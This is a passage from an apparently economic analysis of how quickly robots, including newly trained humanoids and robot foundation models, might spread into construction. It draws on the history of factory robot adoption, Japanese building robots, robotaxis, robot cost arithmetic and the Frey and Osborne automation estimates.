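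Governments competing for industrial and military power might waive planning rules for robot factories and power plants, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Governments would have less reason to do this for housing, so a country could build factories very quickly while homes remained scarce.

### Ten times the goods

GDP might not grow explosively even if industrial output did. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their forecast concerns physical goods, buildings and infrastructure, and that GDP could grow much more slowly. They point to American farming, which became vastly more productive after 1900 but shrank to less than 1 percent of GDP because people didn't want to eat much more food.

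Industry, including construction and mining, makes up about 25 percent of world GDP. Suppose robots raised its output tenfold in ten years, or 26 percent a year, while everything else stayed the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between industrial output and the rest, total output would rise by only 29 percent, or 2.6 percent a year. With an elasticity of one, it would rise by 78 percent, or 5.9 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti could therefore be roughly right about GDP growth even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the number of factories.

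## How fast did earlier robots spread, in factories and on building sites?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future robots could double in number about twice a year. In the United States in the 1980s, the number of industrial robots in use doubled about every three and a half years, and growth has slowed since. Japanese contractors began making construction robots more than forty years ago, but most of the machines never got past trials. Forecasters will get very different answers depending on which of these two histories they use as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases treated as comparable to the new one.

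### From one car plant to five million robots

An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm that can switch between jobs such as welding, painting and loading other machines. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. It was made by Unimation and ran for 100,000 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Other buyers were slow to follow. The New York Review of Books reports that Unimation had sold no more than thirty robots by 1964, and that the earliest models cost $40,000 to $100,000 each and were hardly cheaper to run than a worker was to employ.

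| Date | Robots in use in the United States | Growth a year since the previous count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1982 | 7,000 | |
| September 1991 | 37,000 | 21 |
| Early 1995 | 53,000 | 11 |
| Late 2004 | 142,000 | 11 |
| 2019 | 293,200 | 5 |

The 1982 estimate comes from Hunt and Hunt's *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), and the 1991 estimate from the Los Angeles Times. The later figures come from WardsAuto, the Robotic Industries Association's *North American Robotics Market Rises 13% in First Nine Months of 2004* (2004) and Assembly Magazine. Counting methods differ among these sources, so the growth rates are approximate.

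The world had about 50,000 robots in 1982, excluding those in Communist countries, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. The total reached 720,000 by the end of 1998 (*UN World Robot Statistics 1999*) and 5 million in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The number therefore grew about 18 percent a year from 1982 to 1998 and about 7 percent a year afterwards.

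Factories buy robots in waves. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* reports that world robot sales passed 80,000 in 1990, fell to 53,000 in 1993 and stood at 78,100 in 2001. A forecast that extended the boom of the 1980s would have been too high for more than a decade.

China accounts for most of the recent growth. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total and more than the entire US stock in 2019. Factories installed about 38,500 in the United States, about 36,200 in Japan and just under 25,000 in Germany. The federation expects annual installations worldwide to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year.

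Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers in China installed 96,400 robots, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Together these industries accounted for 72 percent of the country's installations. Their factories can bring parts to a robot that stays in place, but a robot on a building site has to move to each task.

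Robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 employees, allows comparisons between countries of different sizes. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives the International Federation of Robotics' figures for 2024.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 |
| Singapore | 818 |
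| Germany | 449 |
| Japan | 446 |
| United States | 307 |
| China | 166 |
| World average | 132 |

South Korea, Singapore and Germany still lead in the federation's newest release, *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). China ranks only 22nd because its statistics office revised its labour data, changing the number of workers in the calculation but not the number of robots.

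The United States has one robot for every 33 factory employees, 63 years after the first one was installed. Robots are much rarer across the whole American economy, where the Century Foundation reports 1.81 per thousand workers in 2017, up from 0.75 in 2009.

### The forecasts for 1990

In the early 1980s *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Business Week* ran cover stories or special reports on robots. According to one forecast, as many as 1.5 million robot technicians would be working in the United States by 1990. Hunt and Hunt, researchers at an employment institute in Michigan, replied that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, so each robot would have needed ten technicians.

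Hunt and Hunt made their own forecast by estimating how many robots car plants and other factories would use for welding, assembly, painting, loading machines and other work. They also collected forecasts from the industry's trade association, two investment analysts, a panel of experts questioned by the University of Michigan, and Engelberger. The table compares all these forecasts with the 37,000 robots reported in September 1991.

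| Forecaster | US robots expected in 1990 | Forecast ÷ 1991 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan panel | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |

Every forecast was too high, even allowing several extra months for the robots to arrive. At the growth rates in the first table, the United States reached 50,000 robots around 1994, 100,000 around 2001 and 150,000 around 2006, so the most optimistic forecasts were about fifteen years early.

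Small differences in growth rates matter a lot when the starting number is small. Hunt and Hunt expected the number of robots to grow by 30 to 40 percent a year. They calculated that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 in eight years at the lower rate and about 100,000 at the higher one. The actual growth rate was about 21 percent.

Their book also described numerically controlled machine tools, a similar technology that had spread more slowly. These tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, went on sale in the mid-1950s, and many people expected them to transform factories. Their number grew by about 15 percent a year between 1965 and 1981. After 25 years they made up only 3 to 4 percent of metal-cutting machine tools, partly because small firms found them too expensive and lacked programmers.

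Hunt and Hunt warned against making too much of the comparison. Applying 15 percent annual growth to the 7,000 robots of 1982 would have given them a forecast of about 24,000 by September 1991, about a third below the reported figure. The middle of their own forecast range, 75,000, was twice the reported figure. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 42,000, which is fairly close to the reported figure, though one success could be luck.

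The forecasters also overestimated how many robots buyers would order. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. It planned to use 5,000 of them for assembly, which robots could hardly do yet. By 1987 GMFanuc, its joint venture with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, had lost $90 million in orders from car makers that were short of sales and cash.

The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reports that shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989 while imports doubled. Their total rose by only about 6 percent. The department blamed the slow growth on robots that were too complicated, unrealistic hopes for productivity, old machinery that did not work well with robots, and a plentiful supply of cheaper workers. Japan, Sweden and West Germany, where workers were scarce, adopted robots faster.

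For *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), Ayres and Miller asked 16 companies that used robots what share of the work in 32 occupations the machines could do. By Hunt and Hunt's account, they concluded that existing robots could in theory replace about 1 million of the 8 million factory operators in the United States, and that robots with simple sight or touch could replace 3 million. They expected this to take at least twenty years. They did not predict how many robots there would be in 1990, though they are often grouped with forecasters who did.

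This is an estimate of exposure, like those forecasters now make for AI. Ayres and Miller also thought more advanced robots could conceivably replace almost all factory operators by 2025. That year has passed, and American factories still have many more people than robots.

### Productivity went up, and some places lost jobs

*Robots at Work*, a 2018 paper by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, tests whether robots made industries more productive, using data from 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Industries that were already growing fast might have bought more robots, so a simple comparison could wrongly credit robots for that growth. To reduce this risk, Graetz and Michaels looked at how much of each industry's work in 1980 was in occupations that robots later proved able to replace. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Robots also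 raised TFP and lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but less-skilled workers' share of it did fall.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by the growth of robots in that industry in Europe, then adding up the results. Using European growth kept local American conditions, such as a failing car plant, from distorting the measure. For example, if a fifth of an area's workers make cars, and European carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers while other industries added none, the area's exposure is two robots per thousand workers.

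They found that employment and wages fell in more exposed areas, with about six jobs lost for each robot. They estimated a smaller national loss of about three jobs per robot, because cheaper goods create some jobs elsewhere. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts the local estimates as high quality but argues that the national figures depend on unrealistic assumptions. The criticism is fair because comparing areas only shows how they differ from one another.

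In the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, only about 2 percent of American firms reported using robots, but those firms employed roughly 16 percent of workers. Hunt and Hunt had correctly predicted that robots would spread mostly among large firms. We can learn little about building sites from these studies of jobs and productivity, because builders owned so few robots that there was almost no effect to measure.

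### Why Japan's building robots stayed in trials

Japan in the 1980s should have been a good place for construction robots because wages were high, skilled workers were scarce, and a few very large contractors paid for their own research. Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, dates the first construction robot to 1983, when the SSR-1 began spraying fireproofing. Other machines finished concrete, welded steel, inspected tiles or put up wallboard.

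*Application of Robots to the Construction Sites* (Miyaguchi, 2021) reports that the construction industry developed more than 160 types of robot between 1980 and 2000. Miyaguchi is a researcher at the contractor Takenaka, which made over 20 of them. Hardly any of the 160 types came into wide use. The machines were large and heavy because their designers wanted them to replace a skilled worker's whole sequence of tasks. They needed power cables and a trained operator, and they took a lot of work to transport and install.

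Potter found that many of the robots did their tasks very efficiently, but took a long time to set up and dismantle and could not reach into narrow spaces. Other workers had to keep a safe distance, which delayed other work on the site. When a robot finished early, the next task often became the bottleneck. Japan's contractors were large enough to avoid many of the problems of small American firms, so small firm size cannot be the only obstacle to adopting new machines.

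The contractors then tried to make the site more like a factory. Shimizu's SMART system, first used on a bank building in 1991, covered the top four floors. Automated hoists lifted prefabricated floors and walls into place, robots welded the steel frame, and jacks raised the whole factory after each floor was finished. Most of the other large contractors developed something similar, and they used these systems on at least 60 buildings. The table gives results that Potter collected, mostly from the contractors.

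| System | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Big Canopy (Obayashi) | 75% less labour to erect a floor |
| T-Up (Taisei) | 70% fewer working hours |
| ABCS (Obayashi) | 2–3 months saved on 20 storeys, 6 months on 40 |
| SMART (Shimizu) | 15% less construction time, on large buildings |
| MCCS | No time saved on 8 storeys |
| AMURAD (Kajima) | Pays for itself after about 8 buildings |

The largest labour savings were mostly on particular parts of the work, such as erecting floors, so they overstate the saving on a finished building. Setting up the factory usually took about a month, and sometimes two or three, which ruled out the low buildings that make up most construction. Potter estimates that Kajima would have needed at least twenty years to put up the eight buildings required to recover the cost of AMURAD. In the Michigan survey that Hunt and Hunt cite, American manufacturers wanted a robot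 to pay for itself in two to three years.

Construction robots also improved slowly because a contractor had to wait months or years for the next building to test a change, while a car maker can adjust a robot and see the result the same day. Potter puts the cost of each attempt in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2021 he could find no sign that any of the systems was still in use, although Shimizu was still developing robots.

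### Smaller robots for smaller jobs

Claims Journal (2018) reports that Shimizu's later robots cut the number of workers needed for their tasks to about a third or a quarter, but could handle only 1 percent of all construction work. A Shimizu executive said that reaching even 10 percent would be a major challenge and might cost too much.

A 30-storey office tower takes about half a million days of labour, a figure that has hardly changed over the years, according to CREtech's *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers*. If robots can handle 1 percent of the work with a quarter of the people it now takes, they save about 3,750 days, or 0.75 percent of the total. If they could handle 10 percent with the same reduction in labour, they would save 37,500 days.

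Takenaka learned from its failures and now makes simple robots for chores that many trades share. Miyaguchi explains that workers from more than fifty occupations pass through a building site, so a machine for only one of them has a limited effect. One new robot follows a person while carrying up to 600 kilograms of materials, and another slides under an ordinary cart and lifts it. Rental companies have bought them and report high use. A builder who rents a machine also does not have to keep it busy all year.

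Takenaka's sweeping robot clears up the fluffy debris that falls when workers spray fireproofing. It weighs less than 30 kilograms, and workers mark out its area with ordinary traffic cones. Miyaguchi reports that the robot raised the area one worker could spray from 80 to 125 square metres a day. Sweeping took only a fifth to a quarter of the working day, so eliminating it entirely should have raised the area to at most about 107 square metres. Something else must have improved too, or the workers in the test spent more time than usual on sweeping.

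American firms have also brought out machines for single tasks, most of which still need people to do the rest of the job. The bricklaying machine SAM works best on long, straight walls, and a mason follows it to finish the joints. TyBot ties reinforcing bars on bridge decks after ironworkers place them. Canvas developed a machine that finishes the joints between drywall sheets, but people hang the sheets first. Dusty Robotics' layout machine prints wall positions on a concrete floor, which saves measuring, but carpenters still build the walls.

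### Doubling the speed of a tenth of the work

Suppose a building job takes 1,000 hours of site labour, and one task, such as finishing drywall, takes 100 of them. If a robot doubles the speed of that task, the task takes 50 hours and the whole job takes 950, so output per site hour rises by 5.3 percent. Even if the robot did the task with no site labour at all, output per site hour would rise by only 11.1 percent.

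On a real site the saving would be smaller. Suppose it takes 15 hours of labour to deliver, set up and remove the robot. People also have to do a fifth of the task by hand, because the robot cannot reach corners and awkward spots, and other trades lose 10 hours waiting for it to get out of their way.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Hours for the job | Rise in output per site hour (%) |
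|---|---|---|
| Robot doubles the speed of the task | 950 | 5.3 |
| 15 hours to deliver, set up and remove it | 965 | 3.6 |
| People do a fifth of the task by hand | 975 | 2.6 |
| Other trades lose 10 hours | 985 | 1.5 |

These hypothetical delays remove more than two-thirds of the gain, even though the robot works as fast as its maker promised. On a job a tenth of the size, the same robot would cut the task from 10 hours to 6, but the 15 hours of set-up would raise the job's total from 100 hours to 111, even if nobody had to wait.

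Factories also pay a lot for set-up, but they can spread the cost over many products, while a builder has to pay for transport and set-up again at every site. In estimates from 1982 that Hunt and Hunt reproduce, a system of twelve welding robots for a car plant cost $2.5 million, of which the robots were $850,000. The rest paid for welding equipment, conveyors, controls, installation and lost production. If the plant welded 200,000 cars a year for five years, the whole system would cost $2.50 a car.

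Even the full 5.3 percent is a one-time gain. To raise productivity by 1 percent a year for ten years, every builder would need two such robots, each doubling the speed of a different tenth of the work, with no time lost to set-up or waiting. Prices would change by less, because installation is less than half the cost of putting up a house. Cutting installation labour by 5 percent would lower the cost of the house by at most about 2 percent, before counting the price of the robot.

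Forecasters can also use the factory record to estimate how many site robots to expect. If American builders had 7,000 robots today and added them as quickly as American factories did after 1982, they would have about 42,000 in ten years, or one for every 190 of the roughly 8 million people who work in construction. If each robot did the work of three people, the robots would replace about 1.6 percent of the sector's labour. The earlier illustration, in which 40 percent of the sector used machines for half of its site work, implied replacing about 15 percent, more than nine times as much.

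## Will robots that learn spread faster than earlier ones?

The estimate of 42,000 construction robots in ten years assumes that builders will add them as fast as American factories added robots after 1982. Engineers programmed those factory robots to repeat set movements. Developers now train robots on examples, which could lower some of the costs that slowed the spread of the earlier machines.

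A robot that can see where a part is should need fewer of the conveyors and controls that made welding systems expensive in 1982. Small firms without programmers could use one too, because an ordinary worker can teach it a task by demonstrating it. A robot that can learn several tasks could also be used for more of the year. But it would still be as heavy, and firms would still have to deliver it to the site and keep other trades out of its way.

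### How a robot learns a task

Most of the new systems use a robot foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on many tasks before adapting it to particular ones. The commonest kind is the vision-language-action model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the American company Physical Intelligence. It works roughly like this:

1. The developers start with a model that has already learned to connect images and words. π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
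2. People guide robots through tasks such as folding a shirt. The developers record the camera images, the positions of the joints and the movements, and describe each stretch in words, such as "open the fridge door".
3. They train the model to predict the next short stretch of movement from the recent images, the joint positions and the instruction. A smaller network attached to the first generates the movements quickly enough to control the robot.
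4. At work, the robot carries out part of the predicted movement, takes new images and predicts again.

Developers used to train mostly on good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also use failed attempts and videos of people. They label each recording with its speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, because a model trained on the unlabeled mix would learn an average of good and bad technique. An operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

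Robots also improve with practice. *π*0.6* (2025) reports that training on a robot's own attempts more than doubled successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate.

Some skills also transfer between machines. The model π0.7 folded T-shirts on a robot that had never trained on laundry, and did it as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering the same robot. A person can talk the robot through a new job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The developers then train the model on that coaching so that the robot can do the job alone. If this worked on a building site, an electrician could teach a robot to fit a new type of cable clip without calling the manufacturer.

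Network connections are also a problem on sites. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system that runs mostly in a data centre, with only a small decoder on the robot. Physical Intelligence also offers its models over the internet, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that some early users had trouble with their network connections. Connections are likely to be worse in a half-finished basement.

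### Success in unfamiliar homes

Builders would gain most from robots that can work somewhere new without more training. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's robots put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets in three homes that were not in the training data. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots finished 56 percent of the trials, which were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9 percent for a version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

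The table sets this result beside earlier ones that the researchers Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, collected for Epoch AI.

| Developer and task | Conditions | Success (%) | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics, folding napkins | Uniform items, 24-hour run | 99.4 | 60% |
| Figure, sorting packages | Conveyor belt, one-hour run | 95 | About 25% |
| Physical Intelligence, folding jeans and similar clothes | Harder items | 75 | 10% or less for jeans |
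| Physical Intelligence, "Robot Olympics" tasks such as using a key | Varied precise tasks | 52 | About 20% with the key |
| Figure, housework | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56 | Four towels in over five minutes |

The towel timing comes from *Figure新模型来了*, by the Chinese outlet 智东西 (2026). The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but success is highest where the items and surroundings vary least. Warehouse robots that pick goods from shelves fit this pattern. Rivière and Denain put these robots' reliability above 99 percent, in places that companies can design around the robot.

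A long task also gives a robot more chances to fail. If making a bed took ten equally difficult steps, a robot would need to succeed at 94 percent of the steps to finish 56 percent of the beds. To finish 99 percent, it would need to succeed at 99.9 percent of the steps.

Builders would want to know how many hours a robot runs between failures, but developers seldom publish that figure. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 percent success rate, which works out to about five failures, or one every five hours. None of them required a person to step in. In cleaning, Loki Robotics has run eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but people had to take control remotely in many unusual situations.

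Building sites are harder than any of these places because they change every day. Rivière and Denain found mostly specialised machines there, each built for a single step such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. Actor, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has since used that company's models to run a wheel loader with nobody in the cab, filling a dump truck at a commercial job in Utah. Scooping loose material tolerates errors of several centimetres, so earthmoving may be one of the first site jobs that trained robots take over. Physical Intelligence writes that robotic construction "requires an entire company".

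### Can a robot learn touch from video?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on videos of people working, which record how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, although she could still see the match and move her fingers normally.

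Brooks also answers the objection that training on huge amounts of data has worked before. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures, but they have no comparable way to store and replay touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

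Developers have partly answered him. Figure's newer robots have touch sensors in their fingertips, and *Introducing Helix 02* lists those sensors among the model's inputs. But the videos people film of their own chores still contain no touch data, and Figure is spending a billion dollars on such videos, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). Dyna Robotics (2026) has trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video.

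Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent is strong evidence that human data helps with housework. It is weaker evidence for tasks that depend on touch, because towels and bedding tolerate imprecise handling. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot can fold a towel with a simple pinch and see whether its grip is good. Holson also proposed harder challenges for humanoids, which Physical Intelligence attempted in its "Robot Olympics". Its robot turned a key in a lock, which seems to need touch, but the average success rate across the challenges was only about half.

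The best evidence against Brooks's forecast comes from a factory. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with 99 percent reliability and at human speed. If this saves CATL money, the forecast has already failed, though on a repeated task in a controlled place.

Many building trades need touch as much as lighting a match does. A plumber feels when a thread has crossed, and an electrician pulling cable through a wall can't see the far end. Brooks's argument is weaker for carrying boards or levelling soil, and for machines with special tools in place of hands, such as a drywall-finishing robot with a built-in sander.

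### Many humanoids are sold, but few do productive work

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Rivière and Denain list prices of $13,500 for Unitree's G1, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure 03. Sacra's *Figure AI* puts Figure's rental price at about $1,000 a month, including maintenance. At that rate, Figure would need almost eleven years to earn $130,000 from one robot, so either the robot costs far less than that to make or Figure is renting it out at a loss to win customers.

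Sales of humanoid robots are growing very quickly. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide (Smart Analytics Global, cited in GDN Online, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone, a figure from a Chinese industry report (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months (HumanoidMegaHub).

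Most of these robots do not replace workers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the first-half total at just over 22,000 and gives the uses:

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | Over 60 |
| Service and guidance, such as shops | About 19 |
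| Manufacturing | 13 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5 |

Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, far fewer than the 655,000 ordinary industrial robots expected for 2026. Counterpoint's categories don't include construction. Even a robot in a factory may only be there on trial. Figure's earlier robots helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, and 40 of its newer ones now work at the same plant, according to Sacra. These robots do real work, but 40 is a small number for a car plant.

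Forecasts depend a good deal on who makes them, and sellers and investment banks tend to expect the most.

| Forecaster | Interest | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Sells humanoids | Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Sells chips for robots | Problem solved within "a few years" of March 2025 |
| RBC Capital Markets | Investment bank | $9 trillion market by 2050 |
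| Omdia | Market research | 2.6 million shipped a year by 2035 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Market research | 60,000 shipped in 2026, 500,000 by 2030 |
| Continuum Economics | Economic research | Wide adoption not before the mid-2030s |
| Rodney Brooks | Sells wheeled robots | No profitable dexterous humanoid for over ten years from 2025 |

Huang's remark appears in Scientific American, Omdia's forecast in the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and the mid-2030s date in Continuum Economics' *AI and U.S. Productivity* (2026). Both market research forecasts imply that shipments will grow by about 70 percent a year, one for ten years and the other for four. That is about twice the rate forecast for factory robots in the 1980s, which proved too optimistic. Humanoid shipments have recently grown by well over 70 percent a year, but shows and laboratories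 bought most of the robots. Their demand will run out long before sales reach 2.6 million a year, so the forecasts depend on robots learning to do paid work.

### What happened to driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the closest precedent for robots that learn a physical job in public. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing by 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that such cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Neither forecast came true. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors, which had planned a service for 2019, stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in 2024.

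Alphabet's Waymo began charging passengers around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, fifteen years after the DARPA race that showed a car could drive itself across a desert. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city add up to more than 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

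Forecasters in 2016 correctly predicted that self-driving cars would work but misjudged when. Once its cars were reliable enough to run without a driver, Waymo took about six years to reach 14 cities. It spread faster than factory robots did, but more slowly than software does because it had to buy cars and open each city separately.

Waymo also shows that a working machine can be unproductive much of the time. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, but nearly half of the miles had no passenger. A site robot would similarly be unproductive while it waited for materials or for another crew to finish.

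Construction robots have to be more precise than self-driving cars. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. However, most mistakes with a sheet of plasterboard don't kill anyone, so builders could start using robots that are much less reliable than Waymo's cars had to be, as long as the mistakes are cheap to correct.

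### The hourly cost of a robot

Whether they are cheap enough depends on how the robot's costs compare with a labourer's. An American construction labourer earns very roughly $25 an hour, and payroll taxes, insurance and benefits might raise the employer's cost to $35. The cost of having a robot do the work that a person does in an hour is:

Cost = (M + S) ÷ v + n × (1 − p) × r × W

- M is the cost of the machine for each hour it works.
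- S is the cost, per robot-hour, of someone to move it, charge it and give it instructions.
- v is its speed as a share of a person's.
- n is the number of tasks a person does in an hour.
- p is the share of tasks the robot completes correctly.
- r is the number of hours a person needs to put a failure right.
- W is the hourly cost of that person.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts five years, needs $5,000 a year for power and repairs, and works 2,000 hours a year. M is then $7.50. If one person looks after ten robots, S is $3.50. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the cost before any failures is ($7.50 + $3.50) ÷ 0.5 = $22, well below $35.

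Suppose a person does 20 tasks an hour, so the robot does 80 in an eight-hour shift. The table shows the full cost if each failure takes ten minutes or an hour of someone's time.

| Tasks done correctly (%) | Failures per shift | Cost if a failure takes ten minutes ($) | Cost if a failure takes an hour ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 35 | 73 | 330 |
| 95 | 4 | 28 | 57 |
| 99 | 0.8 | 23 | 29 |
| 99.9 | 0.08 | 22 | 23 |

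When each failure lasts an hour, raising the success rate from 95 to 99 percent saves $28, while halving the price of the robot saves only $5. Even if the robot were free, using it would cost $47 at a 95 percent success rate, which is more than the labourer costs. Falling humanoid prices are therefore a poor guide to when builders will buy the robots.

Speed and idle time matter too. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot costs $44 even if it never fails. A warehouse could cut that to $24 by running the robot 6,000 hours a year, if upkeep didn't rise. A building site that works one shift can't run it that long. If the robot also stood idle for half of that shift, it would cost $37 even at half a person's speed and with no failures.

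Failures are much easier to fix in some jobs than in others. When a robot drops a bag of debris, someone picks it up in a minute, but a bad pipe joint behind a finished wall can take days to repair. The first trained robots on building sites will therefore probably carry, sweep and dig. These robots could spread faster than the Japanese machines of the 1980s did, especially if builders can rent one that does several of those jobs. For plumbing, wiring and most carpentry, the record of earlier machines remains the better guide to how fast robots will spread until they fail much less often in places they were not trained in.

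Practice halved the failure rate in the laundry and espresso tests. A robot that fails 44 percent of the time, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, would need five to six such halvings to reach 99 percent success and nearly nine to reach 99.9 percent. Later halvings may be harder than the first, because the remaining failures come from rarer situations.

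## How reliable are expert predictions about automating physical jobs?

Trained robots have spent little time in paid work outside factories and warehouses, so forecasters often ask experts to judge how fast they will improve. Even within the industry, estimates of when humanoid robots will be ready for the market range from two years to ten, according to Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market could be anywhere from two years to a decade away* (2026). Chen Jianyu, who founded the Chinese robot maker Robot Era, expects it to take five to ten years, because robots are not yet reliable enough for industry and cannot handle homes they have not trained in.

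Forecasts about robots have usually been too optimistic. Every forecast that Hunt and Hunt collected in the early 1980s was too high, and carmakers' promises of driverless taxis were also overly hopeful. Researchers have since tried to make expert judgement more systematic by rating hundreds of occupations or surveying large panels.

### Seventy labels for 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk from computers. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O*NET job descriptions and labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

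They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to rate all 702 occupations in their data. It used nine O*NET ratings of things they thought machines found hard:

- Handling things: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- Creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Dealing with people: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

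The classifier gives each occupation a score, f, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means 50 percent, a score of 2 means 88 percent and a score of −1.7 means about 15 percent.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one random occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, the classifier would rank the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. This suggests that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but they could still be systematically wrong, and Frey and Osborne had no set of fully automated occupations to check them against.

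| US occupation | Probability of computerisation (%) | Researchers' own label |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 1 | 0 |
| Childcare workers | 8 | 0 |
| Electricians | 15 | None |
| Plumbers | 35 | 0 |
| Home health aides | 39 | None |
| Carpenters | 72 | None |
| Personal care aides | 74 | None |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79 | None |
| Bricklayers | 82 | None |
| Construction labourers | 88 | None |
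| Taxi drivers | 89 | 1 |
| Roofers | 90 | None |
| Operators of construction equipment | 95 | None |

Frey and Osborne labelled only two building trades, plumbers as not fully automatable (0) and sheet metal workers as fully automatable (1). The classifier estimated probabilities for the other trades from a mixture of labelled jobs that included surgeons, dishwashers and paralegals. Its estimates sometimes contradicted the labels. For example, Frey and Osborne judged that machines could not do all of a waiter's job, but the classifier gave waiters a 94 percent probability of automation. The researchers intended the classifier to correct mistaken labels, but its nine input ratings may not have reflected the reasons for their judgment.

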